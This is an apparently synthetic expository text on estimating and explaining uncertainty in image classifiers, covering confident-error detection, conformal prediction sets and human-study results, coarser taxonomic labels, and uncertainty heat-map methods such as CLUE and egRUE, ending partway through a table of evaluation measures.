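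Other methods matched or beat CANARY in some tests. On ResNet-50, it was effectively tied with SIRC, an older method that combines confidence with the overall size of the residual. On ImageNet-A with ConvNeXt, the Trust Score had an AUROC of 0.734, compared with 0.712 for CANARY and 0.698 for confidence. But with ResNet-50 on the same images, the Trust Score fell to 0.420, which is worse than guessing. CANARY avoids such drops because it keeps most of the weight on confidence, with $w$ between 0.70 and 0.95 in all the networks. The evidence for CANARY so far comes from its inventors' own tests, which have not yet included medical images.

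### Errors that still get through

Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect a wrong answer if the image's features are typical of the wrong label. *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors* (Bennette, Maurer and Sisti, 2020) describes an example from earlier research, in which a network trained on dark dogs and pale cats was highly confident that pale dogs were cats. If the network has learned to treat pale fur as a sign of a cat, it can label a pale dog a cat with high confidence, and the dog can also lie close to the cats in feature space. Confidence, the Trust Score and CANARY could then all miss the error.

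The scores help detect other errors, but often not well enough. On ImageNet-A, CANARY raised ResNet-50's AUROC only from 0.554 to 0.556, so the ranking remained close to chance. In the medical benchmark, every dataset had scores with an AUROC above 0.75, but on most datasets a threshold that rejected 20 per cent of the right answers still let through a very high share of the errors.

Bennette and colleagues propose looking for confident errors before relying on a classifier. Even a perfectly calibrated classifier should mislabel about two of 40 images if its average confidence on them is 0.95. They therefore look for groups with many more errors than that, dividing the number of errors found by the number expected from the confidences. Six errors among those 40 images would give a ratio of 3 and suggest a systematic weakness.

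To choose which images a person should check, Bennette and colleagues measure how much they must alter each image's pixels before the predicted label changes. They compare this amount with the usual amount for images predicted with similar confidence, and put images whose labels change unusually easily at the top of the list, since the network may have relied on a fragile feature. They report that the search found errors at a higher rate than confidence implied, even after temperature scaling. Someone still has to label the selected images, and the method can only find weaknesses that occur in the collection being searched. For example, if the network mislabels pale dogs as cats, the search can't reveal this unless the collection contains pale dogs.

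## Does a list of possible answers say more than one answer with a score?

When a classifier abstains, the user gets no label, even if the network had narrowed the bird down to a sparrow or a finch. A prediction set keeps this information by listing the labels that remain plausible. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues set out in 2005, builds these sets so that they contain the true label at a rate the developer chooses, such as 90 per cent. In experiments, people generally labelled images more accurately with prediction sets than without help. But long sets were less useful than short ones, and on easy images a single answer with a score sometimes worked better.

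### Building a prediction set

The common version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained classifier and separate labelled images for calibration. Suppose a developer has 99 calibration images and wants 90 per cent of the prediction sets to contain the true label.

1. Run each calibration image through the network and compute its score, which is 1 minus the probability of the true class. A sparrow that gets 0.84 for "sparrow" has a score of 0.16, and a finch that gets only 0.11 for "finch" has a score of 0.89.
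2. Sort the scores and find the threshold $\hat q$. Its rank is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, where $n$ is the number of calibration images and $\alpha$ is the share of sets allowed to miss. Here the rank is 100 × 0.9 = 90. Suppose the 90th smallest score is 0.72.
3. For a new image $x$, include every label whose score is no higher than the threshold:

$$C(x) = \{\,y : 1 - p_y(x) \le \hat q\,\}$$

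With a threshold of 0.72, the set includes every class with a probability of at least 0.28. If the network gives sparrow 0.50, finch 0.33, wren 0.12 and robin 0.05, the set is {sparrow, finch}.

The method relies on exchangeability, which means that shuffling the 99 calibration images and the new one would not change how likely the data are. Images drawn at random from the same source meet this condition. If no scores are tied, the new image's score for its true label is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 among the 100 scores. The set misses the true label only if that score is higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, so that it ranks between 91 and 100. The chance of this is 10 in 100, so the set contains the true label with 90 per cent probability.

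This argument doesn't require the network's probabilities to be calibrated. If a network often gives the true label a very low probability, the 90th smallest score rises and the sets get larger, but they still contain the true label as often as the target requires. The target also sets a minimum number of calibration images. For a target of 99 per cent, the threshold would be the largest of the 99 scores, and with fewer than 99 images every set would have to include all the labels.

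### Larger sets for harder images

The simple score can give a difficult image an empty set. With a cutoff of 0.28, this happens to an image with probabilities of 0.27, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.23, although the network is almost completely undecided about it. The same cutoff limits every set to three labels, because four probabilities of 0.28 would add up to 1.12.

Adaptive methods avoid this by giving each label a score equal to the total probability of all the labels ranked above it. Suppose that calibration with this new score gives a threshold of 0.80:

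| Probabilities | Adaptive scores | Labels in the set |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95, 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 | 0, 0.95, 0.98, 0.99 | 1 |
| 0.50, 0.33, 0.12, 0.05 | 0, 0.50, 0.83, 0.95 | 2 |
| 0.27, 0.26, 0.24, 0.23 | 0, 0.27, 0.53, 0.77 | 4 |

The undecided image now gets the longest list. A widely used version called RAPS (regularized adaptive prediction sets) adds two terms:

$$s(x,y) = \rho(x,y) + u\,p_y(x) + \lambda\,\max(0,\; o(x,y) - k)$$

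Here $\rho$ is the total probability of the labels ranked above $y$, and $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, so only part of the label's own probability counts. The last term keeps the sets short by penalising labels whose rank $o$ is greater than $k$. With $k = 5$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, for instance, it adds 0.2 to the score of the seventh label.

### What the 90 per cent covers

The guarantee holds on average across images. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that some applied papers wrongly present conformal sets as "personalized" measures of uncertainty. A 90 per cent guarantee for each image is impossible without assumptions about how the data are distributed. The guarantee is also an average over possible collections of calibration images. With 99 calibration images, the long-run share of sets that contain the true label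 typically differs from 90 per cent by about three percentage points, and with 9,999 images by about 0.3.

Coverage can be close to its target overall and still differ between groups of people. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, built sets for photographs of people labelled by occupation, with a target coverage of 90 per cent. Overall coverage was 89.7 per cent, but it differed by 11.4 percentage points between the age groups with the highest and lowest coverage. The classifier's accuracy also differed between age groups, by up to 22 points.

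The guarantee no longer holds if the new images come from a different source, because the images are then not exchangeable. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) calibrated a CNN on 25,000 ImageNet photographs with a target of 95 per cent. On other undamaged photographs, coverage was 96 per cent and stayed close to the target for both short and long sets. After they added severe blur, snow or frost, coverage was around 80 per cent, though they report this only as an informal observation. Coverage would probably have fallen further if the sets had not grown. For hard images, the median set grew from 15 labels to between 41 and 63, depending on the type of damage.

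### Proposed repairs

Developers can equalise coverage between known groups by calibrating a separate threshold for each, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Every group needs enough calibration images, because a threshold based on a handful is unreliable. Rare classes have the same problem. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (2025) proposes a score that improved results for the worst-served classes while slightly worsening results for the best-served ones. It measured this with simulated users, including an "expert" who finds the true label whenever the set contains it, which real people often fail to do.

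Hullman and colleagues describe two approaches to changing data. One gives more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones, which requires knowing how the data have changed. The other raises or lowers the threshold according to how often recent sets missed the true label. This works only if the true labels arrive soon after the predictions, and a clinic may wait months for a confirmed diagnosis.

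A shortage of data limits guarantees about the most serious errors. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) builds prediction sets for medical images and tests whether the evidence supports claims about severe errors. It could certify an overall limit of 5 per cent in two of three settings, COVID-19 and skin lesions. It could not certify a limit of 1 per cent in any of them, and even a test without errors would not have been enough. To show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 1 per cent, a developer needs 299 severe cases without an error, because $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. Checking several claims at once requires more cases.

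### Does a set help people choose?

A set of possible labels is most useful when it contains the true label and the classifier's top answer is wrong. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), a comparison of models that classify cancers from several kinds of data, found that the set contained the true label in 79.7 per cent of misclassified cases. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the sets, since a set of all possible labels would always contain the true one. Someone also has to pick the right label from the set, and only experiments with people can show how well they do it.

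Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 600 participants and 42,500 responses, including follow-up experiments. The tasks were recognising everyday objects in photographs, naming the emotion in online comments, and identifying what kind of thing a name refers to. In the photograph task, participants saw each object for 0.22 seconds and chose from 20 labels. One group had no help, another saw the classifier's top three labels, and the third saw a conformal set. The fixed lists and the conformal sets included the correct label nearly equally often, but in the photograph task the sets had only 1.68 labels on average.

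In all three tasks, participants were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists or no help, and the differences were statistically significant. For photographs, the advantage over fixed lists was half a standard deviation of participants' accuracy. Conformal sets are shorter, and their length also shows how uncertain the classifier is. Cresswell and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't separate these two benefits. Sets of one label helped most. When the researchers deliberately enlarged the sets in the emotion task, from an average of 2.49 labels to 2.77, accuracy fell from 59.1 to 56.9 per cent.

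The sets did not consistently save time. Participants who had them were clearly faster only in the task with names, and in the emotion task the group without help was fastest. Participants also did worse with sets than without help on several classes that the classifier recognised poorly, such as bandages, batteries and buckets. Cresswell and colleagues had not planned the analysis behind this result, so it is less certain than the main finding. The classifier in the photograph task was a vision transformer, and replacing it with a less accurate one made the sets much less helpful.

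### Easy, hard and damaged images

The experiment by Zhang and colleagues used a CNN, a Wide ResNet with 101 layers, and all 1,000 ImageNet labels. They recruited 600 people and analysed the responses of 599. Each participant labelled 16 photographs, 12 of them damaged by software, with one of four displays: no prediction, the top label with its softmax score, the top ten labels with scores, or a RAPS set without scores. Participants could also search the full list of labels. These are some of the estimated accuracies:

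| Photographs | Average set size | Top label | Top ten | RAPS set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged, hard, smaller sets | 8 | 56% | 65% | 74% |
| Damaged, easy | 17 | 90% | 86% | 80% |
| Damaged, hard, smaller sets | 30 | 17% | 36% | 45% |
| Damaged, hard, larger sets | 91 | 41% | 30% | 51% |

Accuracy with RAPS sets was only 53 per cent on hard, undamaged photographs with larger sets, which averaged 51.5 labels. On easy, damaged photographs, the top label was always right, so the additional labels could only distract. The sets had their clearest advantage on hard, damaged photographs. They contained the true label for nine in ten of these, while the top ten labels contained it for six in ten photographs with smaller sets and two in ten with larger sets.

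Even there, only the smaller sets improved accuracy over no help. With them, accuracy was 45 per cent, compared with 24 per cent for people without predictions. With larger sets, it was 51 per cent, compared with 52 per cent without predictions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that withholding predictions may be better for such images. Each row of the table is based on only ten or 20 photographs. The results may also be too favourable to prediction sets, because the sets for the chosen damaged photographs had higher coverage than the roughly 80 per cent that Zhang and colleagues saw more generally.

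Across all photographs, average accuracy was 66 per cent with sets, 64 per cent with ten labels, 63 per cent with one and 41 per cent without help. The gain from sets over a single label with a score was therefore small. Sets also require a developer to keep the calibration images out of training, and Zhang and colleagues warn that using those images to train a better classifier might help more.

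### Should people have to choose from the set?

In both trials, participants could give an answer that was not in the set. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, tested whether this freedom helps. They collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted noisy photographs into 16 categories using sets from the CNN VGG-19. Alone, people were right 76.0 per cent of the time and the CNN 84.8 per cent. Some participants had to choose from the set, while others could also answer "Other" and pick a different label. Those who had to choose from the set were more accurate across the whole range of competitive coverage targets.

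This is less surprising when the sets usually contain the true label. If 95 of 100 sets contain it, choosing a label outside the set can help with only five images and may cause an error on any of the other 95. If only 80 sets contain the true label because the images have changed, people who must choose from the set will get at least 20 of 100 wrong.

The developer still has to choose a coverage target. A higher target means the list omits the right label less often, but it also makes the lists longer. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez search for the target that gives the highest human accuracy. To speed up the search, they assume that someone who picks the right label from a list would also have picked it from any shorter list that still contained it. They can then infer from one answer how that person would have done with at least half of the remaining targets. Nobody can verify the assumption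 for an individual, but on average people were indeed more accurate with shorter lists, except on very easy images.

Prediction sets can raise people's average accuracy and still lead them to mislabel some images they would have labelled correctly alone. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, define such errors as harm. They propose a method that keeps the errors below a chosen frequency, and report a trade-off between this protection and accuracy. Another option is to show sets only for some images, and *Should I stay or should I show?* (2026) reuses the VGG-19 data to study when to do so.

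### Equal coverage can widen the gap between groups

In the trial with photographs of people at work, calibrating separately for each age group cut the largest coverage gap from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points, as intended. It did this by giving larger sets to the groups that were harder to classify, which raised the largest difference in average set size from 0.75 to 3.16 labels.

Cresswell and colleagues then measured how much the sets helped people, collecting 30,000 responses from 600 participants across three tasks. For photographs of younger people, ordinary conformal sets raised the odds of a correct answer by 34 per cent compared with no help, and sets with equalised coverage raised them by 37 per cent. For older people, ordinary sets raised the odds by 8 per cent, while equalised sets lowered them by 9 per cent. That drop was not statistically significant, so the trial doesn't establish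 that equalised sets harmed this group. However, equalising coverage also made the benefits less equal in the other two tasks, which used text and speech.

Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equalizing set sizes rather than coverage across groups. This makes sense when users can reject the set. If they have to choose from it, their accuracy on a group can't exceed that group's coverage, so the recommendation could disadvantage groups with lower coverage.

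### A set does not rank its members

Suppose one photograph gets 0.50 for sparrow and 0.33 for finch, and another gets 0.33 for sparrow and 0.50 for finch. With the cutoff of 0.28, both produce the set {sparrow, finch}, even though their best guesses differ. Hullman and colleagues object mainly to this loss of information. In statistical decision theory, a rational person chooses the action with the lowest expected loss, and needs the probability of each outcome to find it. Calibrated probabilities provide this, but a set doesn't show which member is more likely, so it doesn't determine what a rational person should do.

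A user might combine the set with prior beliefs, but may mistake the average coverage for the probability that this particular set is right. Suppose that sparrows make up half of all visits to a feeder, finches a third and wrens a sixth, and that a 95 per cent set contains only finch and wren. A user who divided 95 per cent between finch and wren in their usual ratio of two to one, and left 5 per cent for the sparrow, would make this mistake. The result would be about 63 per cent for the finch and 32 per cent for the wren.

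Kiyani and colleagues offered a partial answer in 2025, which Hullman and colleagues discuss. If a cautious user knows only the set and its coverage and wants the best worst-case result, the optimal rule is to choose the action whose largest possible loss over the labels in the set is smallest. Suppose a doctor has a set that contains melanoma and psoriasis. Referring the patient to a specialist has a loss of 5 whatever the disease, while home treatment has a loss of 100 if it is melanoma and 0 if it is psoriasis. Under this rule, the doctor refers the patient, because the largest loss from referral is 5, compared with 100 from home treatment.

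A calibrated probability can lead to a different decision from the cautious rule. If the chance of melanoma is 2 per cent, home treatment has an expected loss of 2 units, less than the loss from referral. A clinic that follows the cautious rule refers every patient whose set includes melanoma, however unlikely the disease is. Whether this is wise depends on how many such patients there are and how many appointments the clinic has.

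Zhang and colleagues sorted the labels in their sets by the network's confidence, so participants could see which ones it scored higher. Cresswell and colleagues withheld the order, and their sets still improved accuracy. People can therefore benefit from a bare set, but the objection remains that it discards information that would help them choose. Printing a calibrated probability beside each label would restore that information, but none of these three trials tested this. They also treated all mistakes as equally serious, so they can't show whether sets help people avoid the most serious ones.

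Probabilities also have limits, because a user may have information that the network lacks. A doctor who has spoken to the patient may have good reason to expect a disease to which the network assigns a low probability. To use such knowledge, *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (2026) has the person, rather than the software, propose the first set of labels. The software then refines that set. It should rarely remove a true label that the person included, and should often add one that the person missed. In the version with several rounds, the software's changes also influence the person's next proposal, so calibrating once beforehand is no longer enough.

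### Giving a coarser answer

A classifier can also indicate uncertainty by giving a broader label, such as a genus instead of a species. Suppose it gives a photograph 0.45 for house sparrow, 0.40 for tree sparrow and 0.15 for chaffinch. The first two species belong to the genus *Passer*, which therefore gets 0.85. If a label needs a probability of at least 0.80, the classifier can't name the species, but it can answer "*Passer*". In general, the classifier starts with the most likely species and moves up the taxonomy until a group's total probability reaches the threshold.

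A coarser label is a prediction set restricted to the groups in the tree. It is easier to read than a list, and developers can calibrate it similarly. For each calibration image, they move up the tree from the most likely species and record the probability of the last group that does not contain the true species, or zero if the most likely species is correct. With 99 images and a 90 per cent target, the threshold is the 90th smallest of these numbers. For a new image, the classifier moves up the tree in the same way and answers with the smallest group whose probability exceeds this threshold. The guarantee again holds only on average, over images from the same source.

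The restriction can make answers much vaguer. If house sparrow and chaffinch each get 0.45, a prediction set can name both. They belong to different families, so the narrowest label in the tree that covers both is a very broad group of songbirds. Coarser labels work best when the classifier confuses close relatives.

Zhang and colleagues measured how far participants' labels were from the truth in WordNet, a hierarchy of concepts that links the ImageNet labels. On hard damaged photographs, answers were on average 3.4 steps away with larger RAPS sets and 4.2 with smaller ones, although accuracy was similar. Even a wrong answer can therefore be close to the right one, and a broader label might have covered both, though the study did not test this. Whether a broader label is useful depends on the decision. "*Passer*" may be enough for a garden bird count, but "*Amanita*" is not enough to decide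 whether a mushroom is safe to eat, because the genus includes both edible species and the death cap.

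## Can an explanation show which part of an image makes the classifier unsure?

A prediction set such as {sparrow, finch} shows that the classifier is unsure between two birds, but not which part of the image made it unsure, such as a blurred beak or a wing hidden behind a leaf. Several methods try to show this with an uncertainty map, a heat map that explains the network's uncertainty instead of its chosen label. In selected pictures, these maps often highlight plausible regions, but it is much less clear whether those regions cause the uncertainty, because the available tests measure different things and some are unreliable.

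An ordinary heat map can make a wrong answer look well founded. In *Conceptualizing Uncertainty*, Roberts, Schulz and colleagues (2025) show a photograph of a white wolf that a ResNet-50 labelled as a Samoyed, a white breed of dog. The explanation of the label highlighted what looked like a Samoyed's ears, face and legs, while the explanation of the uncertainty highlighted a wolf's head, fur and legs, which would give a user a reason to doubt the label. In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) say that explanations of uncertain predictions depend heavily on chance factors in training, such as the random starting weights. They recommend explaining the label when the network is confident and explaining the uncertainty when it is not.

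### Following the gradient of the uncertainty

The simplest method, sensitivity analysis, needs an image and a network with a differentiable uncertainty score, such as the entropy of its averaged predictions. For each pixel, the software computes how much the score would change if the pixel became slightly brighter. It then colours the pixels that would change the score the most.

A large gradient shows that changing a pixel would affect the uncertainty, but not that the pixel caused it. Antorán and colleagues started from an ambiguous handwritten digit and altered its pixels in the direction that lowered the entropy fastest. This made the entropy low, but the resulting image looked like noise, so the change does not show a person what was wrong with the digit.

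UA-Backprop, which Hanjing Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, also uses gradients, but it divides the uncertainty among the parts of the input. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as covering both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Wang and colleagues tested it by blurring or revealing pixels in the order of their scores and tracking how the uncertainty changed.

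### Changing the image until the classifier is sure

CLUE, the method of Antorán and colleagues, searches for a similar image that the classifier would be sure about. To keep the result realistic, it uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on ordinary images. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and the decoder turns a code back into an image. The method works as follows:

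1. Encode the uncertain image $x_0$ to get a starting code $z$.
2. Decode $z$ into an image $x_z$, run this image through the classifier and compute the entropy $H$ of the prediction.
3. Adjust $z$ to reduce the sum of the entropy and the distance from the original image:

$$L(z) = H(x_z) + \lambda \sum_i |x_{z,i} - x_{0,i}|$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 35 times, then show the final image and a map of the pixels that changed.

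The setting $\lambda$ controls how heavily CLUE penalizes changes to the image. Suppose it is 0.01 and the original image has an entropy of 0.9. Pixel changes that add up to 20 and lower the entropy to 0.1 give a total of $0.01 \times 20 + 0.1 = 0.3$. Changes that add up to 100 and lower the entropy to 0.05 give 1.05, so CLUE selects the smaller change. In one example, CLUE redrew only the lower part of an ambiguous digit, which suggests that this part made the classifier unsure.

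An image often has more than one such change, so Antorán and colleagues search for several by starting from slightly different codes. *δ-CLUE* (2021) collects a diverse set of them within a chosen distance of the original code. *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates* (2021) adds a version that summarises the changes for people who audit a whole model.

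To test CLUE on images whose true ambiguity they knew, Antorán and colleagues trained a separate generative model on real data and treated it as the truth. They trained a classifier on images and labels drawn from that model, and used the model to check whether CLUE's changes removed real ambiguity or only lowered the classifier's uncertainty. Their score combines the uncertainty removed with the size of the change, and runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). On MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, CLUE scored 0.27 for aleatoric and 0.26 for epistemic uncertainty, against 0.68 and 0.66 for a single step along the gradient. On data tables with 4 to 23 columns, CLUE was not always the best method.

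In another experiment, machine-learning students compared an uncertain case with a certain one and predicted whether the model would be certain about a third. Ten students worked with each kind of example. They were right 82 per cent of the time with examples from CLUE, 62 per cent with randomly chosen ones and 53 per cent with ones from the gradient method. But the cases came from tables about law students and criminal defendants, with seven columns at most, so the result may not carry over to photographs.

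CLUE's weak point is its decoder. When Antorán and colleagues used a small autoencoder, it could not reproduce every detail of the original digits. Encoding and decoding an image was then enough to lower its entropy, and the maps highlighted changes unrelated to the classifier's uncertainty. Larger autoencoders reduced the problem on MNIST, but photographs have far more detail to reproduce. For an image unlike the training data, CLUE returns the nearest familiar equivalent. Given the apple from the NIST report, it would presumably produce a bird, and the map would cover most of the apple.

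### How the members of an ensemble disagree

One way to explain uncertainty without a generative model is to use an ensemble. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects* (Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2024) measures uncertainty as the variance of the ensemble members' outputs. It makes an ordinary heat map for each member and studies how the heat maps vary together. The members can also be repeated runs of one network with Monte Carlo dropout.

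Suppose the contributions of an image's regions add up to each member's output. If $R_{mi}$ is the contribution of region $i$ in member $m$, the output is $y_m = \sum_i R_{mi}$. Its distance from the average output is then the sum of the regions' distances from their own averages:

$$y_m - \bar y = \sum_i (R_{mi} - \bar R_i)$$

Squaring this sum produces one product for every pair of regions, including each region paired with itself. Averaging over the $M$ members gives

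$$s^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (y_m - \bar y)^2 = \sum_i\sum_j C_{ij}, \qquad C_{ij} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m (R_{mi}-\bar R_i)(R_{mj}-\bar R_j)$$

The variance of the prediction is therefore the sum of all the entries in the covariance matrix $C$. Each diagonal entry is the variance of one region's contribution. Each of the other entries is the covariance between two regions' contributions, which is positive when they tend to rise and fall together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls.

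Bley and colleagues reduce this matrix to a heat map in two ways. The simpler one keeps only the diagonal, which can be misleading, as an example with two regions and three members shows:

| | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Wing | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.67 |
| Prediction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

The covariance between head and wing is −0.67, and it appears twice in the matrix. The four entries add up to 0.67 + 0.67 − 0.67 − 0.67 = 0, as they should, because all three members give the same prediction. A map of the diagonal would still highlight the head and the wing, because the members disagree about how much each part contributes to that prediction.

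The other way adds up each row of the matrix, which gives both regions a value of zero here. It can also show that one region reduces the uncertainty, which a diagonal map cannot do because variances are never negative. If the head contributes 4, 0 and 2 instead, the predictions are 5, 3 and 4, with a variance of 0.67. The diagonal gives 2.67 for the head and 0.67 for the wing, which add up to five times the actual variance. The row sums are 1.33 for the head and −0.67 for the wing, which add up to the actual variance. The wing's value is negative because its contributions partly cancel the disagreement about the head.

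Row sums are also practical for large images. The full matrix for a 224 by 224 pixel photograph has about 2.5 billion entries, but the software does not have to store it, because a pixel's row sum is the covariance between its contribution and the total output.

The result depends on contributions that add up to the output. Finished Grad-CAM maps do not meet this condition, because ReLU has removed their negative cells. Explanation methods that rely on random sampling add noise to the covariance matrix, because their heat maps would differ by chance even if all members were identical.

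The choice of output also matters. If one member gives sparrow, finch and wren logits of 4, 2 and 1 and another gives 14, 12 and 11, the sparrow logit has a variance of 25, yet both members have a confidence of 0.84. For a classifier, explaining the variance of a probability or of the gap between two logits therefore makes more sense. But this variance captures only disagreement, so it is zero if all members give the same, nearly even probabilities for a blurred bird.

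Bley and colleagues report that their explanations were substantially more faithful than those from ordinary explanation methods applied directly to the variance. Their benchmarks were mainly tables of numbers, such as house prices and wine measurements, and differ considerably from photograph classification.

### Missing evidence and conflicting evidence

A region can make a classifier unsure by supporting either no label or several. Deliberative explanations, a 2019 method, deal with the second case by listing ambiguous regions, each with the two classes it leaves open, such as a beak that could belong to a sparrow or a finch. An expert can check such an entry more easily than a patch of colour because it gives the two labels to compare.

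Jeong, Kaplan and colleagues (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty*, make separate maps for missing and conflicting evidence. Their Uncertainty Activation Map starts from an evidential network's belief $b_k$ in each class $k$ and its vacuity, or lack of evidence. For each class, the software also makes an ordinary heat map and scales it to run from 0 to 1. If $G_k(q)$ is the value of that map at pixel $q$, the missing evidence there is

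$$V(q) = 1 - \sum_k b_k\,G_k(q)$$

For conflict, the software considers every pair of classes with beliefs above 0.1. It multiplies several terms that measure how similar and how strong the two heat maps are at that pixel. Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the product simplifies to

$$D_{ij}(q) = \min\big(G_i(q),\,G_j(q)\big)\cdot\frac{b_i+b_j}{2}$$

The final conflict map is the average over all these pairs. If fewer than two classes pass the threshold, it is blank.

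One of their examples is a small photograph of a cat. The network gave "cat" a belief of 0.35 and "dog" 0.37, with a vacuity of 0.28, and the conflict map highlighted the face and upper body. With these beliefs and some invented heat-map values, the formulas give:

| Part of the image | Cat map | Dog map | Missing evidence | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| Ear | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.07 |
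| Background | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The values in the conflict column are reasonable here, but the background has the highest possible value for missing evidence because neither heat map highlights it. It would get the same value if the network were certain of its answer. A bright area on the missing-evidence map may therefore mean only that the area is irrelevant.

The conflict map also misses much of the conflict when two objects support two different labels. In another example, the Statue of Liberty appears with a parachutist, and the network has no label for statues. It gave "parachute" a belief of 0.47 and "church" 0.33, based mostly on two separate parts of the picture. The overall conflict was high, at 0.65, but the formula can register conflict only at pixels where both heat maps are above zero.

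Jeong and colleagues also show a brain scan from a dataset on Alzheimer's disease, with beliefs of 0.49 and 0.36 for two early stages and a vacuity of 0.37. Beliefs and vacuity should add up to one, but these total 1.22, so at least one figure must be wrong. The example is therefore weak support for the claim that the scan lacked evidence.

The researchers tested the maps by removing pixels in order of their scores. Uncertainty rose more when they started with pixels that scored low for missing evidence, and they take this as confirmation that the map works. But an ordinary heat map with its scores reversed would produce the same pattern, because removing the pixels that support the answer makes a network less sure. For conflict, removing the highest-scoring pixels first had more effect in almost all comparisons, but only 5 MNIST images and 33 brain scans showed any conflict to test.

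Jeong and colleagues acknowledge that the method spreads the uncertainty of the whole image over its pixels and does not judge each region separately. A dog's face alone might support a confident answer while its half-hidden body would not. Judging 50 regions separately would take 50 runs of the network instead of one. Shen and colleagues object that vacuity does not measure how much an evidential network has yet to learn, and this objection also applies to the maps.

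### Rebuilding the image

Wang, Duell and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*, locate uncertainty through parts of the image that a network cannot rebuild. Their method, egRUE, adds a decoder to a trained classifier. The decoder learns to reconstruct the training images from the classifier's internal features, and it should do worse on unfamiliar material. For a new image, the software takes these steps:

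1. Reconstruct the image and measure the error $|x_j - \hat x_j|$ at each pixel.
2. Measure how important each pixel is to the prediction with expected gradients, a method that averages gradients over a sample of training images. Convert the results into weights $w_j$ that are never negative and add up to one.
3. Multiply each error by its weight. The products form the uncertainty map, and their sum is the uncertainty score:

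$$\sigma(x) = \sum_j w_j\,|x_j - \hat x_j|$$

Here is an example with three regions of a bird photograph:

| Region | Reconstruction error | Importance | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beak | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.14 |
| Leaves | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| Wing | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |

The total is 0.21, and two thirds of it comes from the beak. An earlier version of the method, without the weights, would have highlighted the leaves, which are hard to rebuild but have little effect on the label. Wang and colleagues show a similar difference on a misclassified blood cell. The unweighted method highlighted every cell, while egRUE mainly highlighted the central cell's nucleus, which had an indented shape typical of an immature cell.

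egRUE did well as an uncertainty score in their tests. On retinal scans, its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.786, compared with 0.757 for an ensemble. Its AUROC for detecting diseases the network had not learned was 0.977, but those scans came from another collection. Scans of familiar diseases from that collection gave almost the same result, 0.961, so the score may respond more to the source of a scan than to an unknown disease. The test of right and wrong answers also included scans from the other collection, which could have helped egRUE if the classifier made more mistakes on them.

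Wang and colleagues also prove that the prediction error lies between two multiples of the uncertainty score, but the proof assumes linear activations and invertible layers, conditions that a CNN with ReLU does not meet. Reconstruction could also miss some uncertainty altogether. If a bird looks exactly like both a sparrow and a finch, the decoder may rebuild it perfectly, and the score will be low even though the bird's class is ambiguous.

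### Naming the source of uncertainty

Heat maps show where a problem lies but not what it is. Roberts and colleagues therefore explain uncertainty with concepts, which are recurring visual patterns such as a wolf's fur or motion blur. Their method takes a trained classifier and a collection of images:

1. Compute an uncertainty score for every image, and fit two overlapping bell curves to the scores. These divide the images into a certain and an uncertain group.
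2. Cut the images into patches and run them through a pretrained network to get features that are never negative.
3. For each group, find a set of concepts that can be added together to approximate the features of its patches. If one concept has the features (2, 1, 0) and another has (0, 0, 3), a patch with features (4, 2, 6) contains two units of each.
4. Vary the amount of each concept and measure how strongly this affects the probability that an image belongs to the uncertain group.

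The output for one image is a ranking of its concepts and a map of where they occur. Averaging over many images gives a list of common sources of uncertainty, which none of the pixel methods provides directly. A developer who found motion blur at the top of that list could look for a faster camera.

Roberts and colleagues tested the concepts with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs, plus images of unknown classes. They made better decisions about which images to reject when they adjusted the uncertainty score using the strongest concept in each image than when they used the score alone. In another test, they damaged a tenth of the photographs with blur or noise and tried to separate these from images that would be useful for retraining. The average area under the curve was 88.4 per cent using concepts and 79.9 per cent using total uncertainty.

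That comparison favours the concepts, because someone first has to identify which of them represent damage, and the plain uncertainty score had no such help. Roberts and colleagues used a small classifier trained to recognise noise instead of a person. The amounts of each concept also worked better than the importance values from step 4, which averaged 86.1 per cent. Roberts and colleagues suspect that changing one concept makes little difference when the classifier is already very unsure about an image. If so, the importance ranking could be least informative for the images that most need explaining. The method also uses patches of a fixed size and can miss fine detail.

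### Testing the maps

Nobody knows the correct uncertainty map for a real photograph, so researchers test for properties that a good map should have. Schiller and colleagues put together eight measures of five properties:

| Property | Test |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Remove the highest-scoring features and track the uncertainty |
| Consistency | Repeat the calculation with other random seeds and compare the maps (two measures) |
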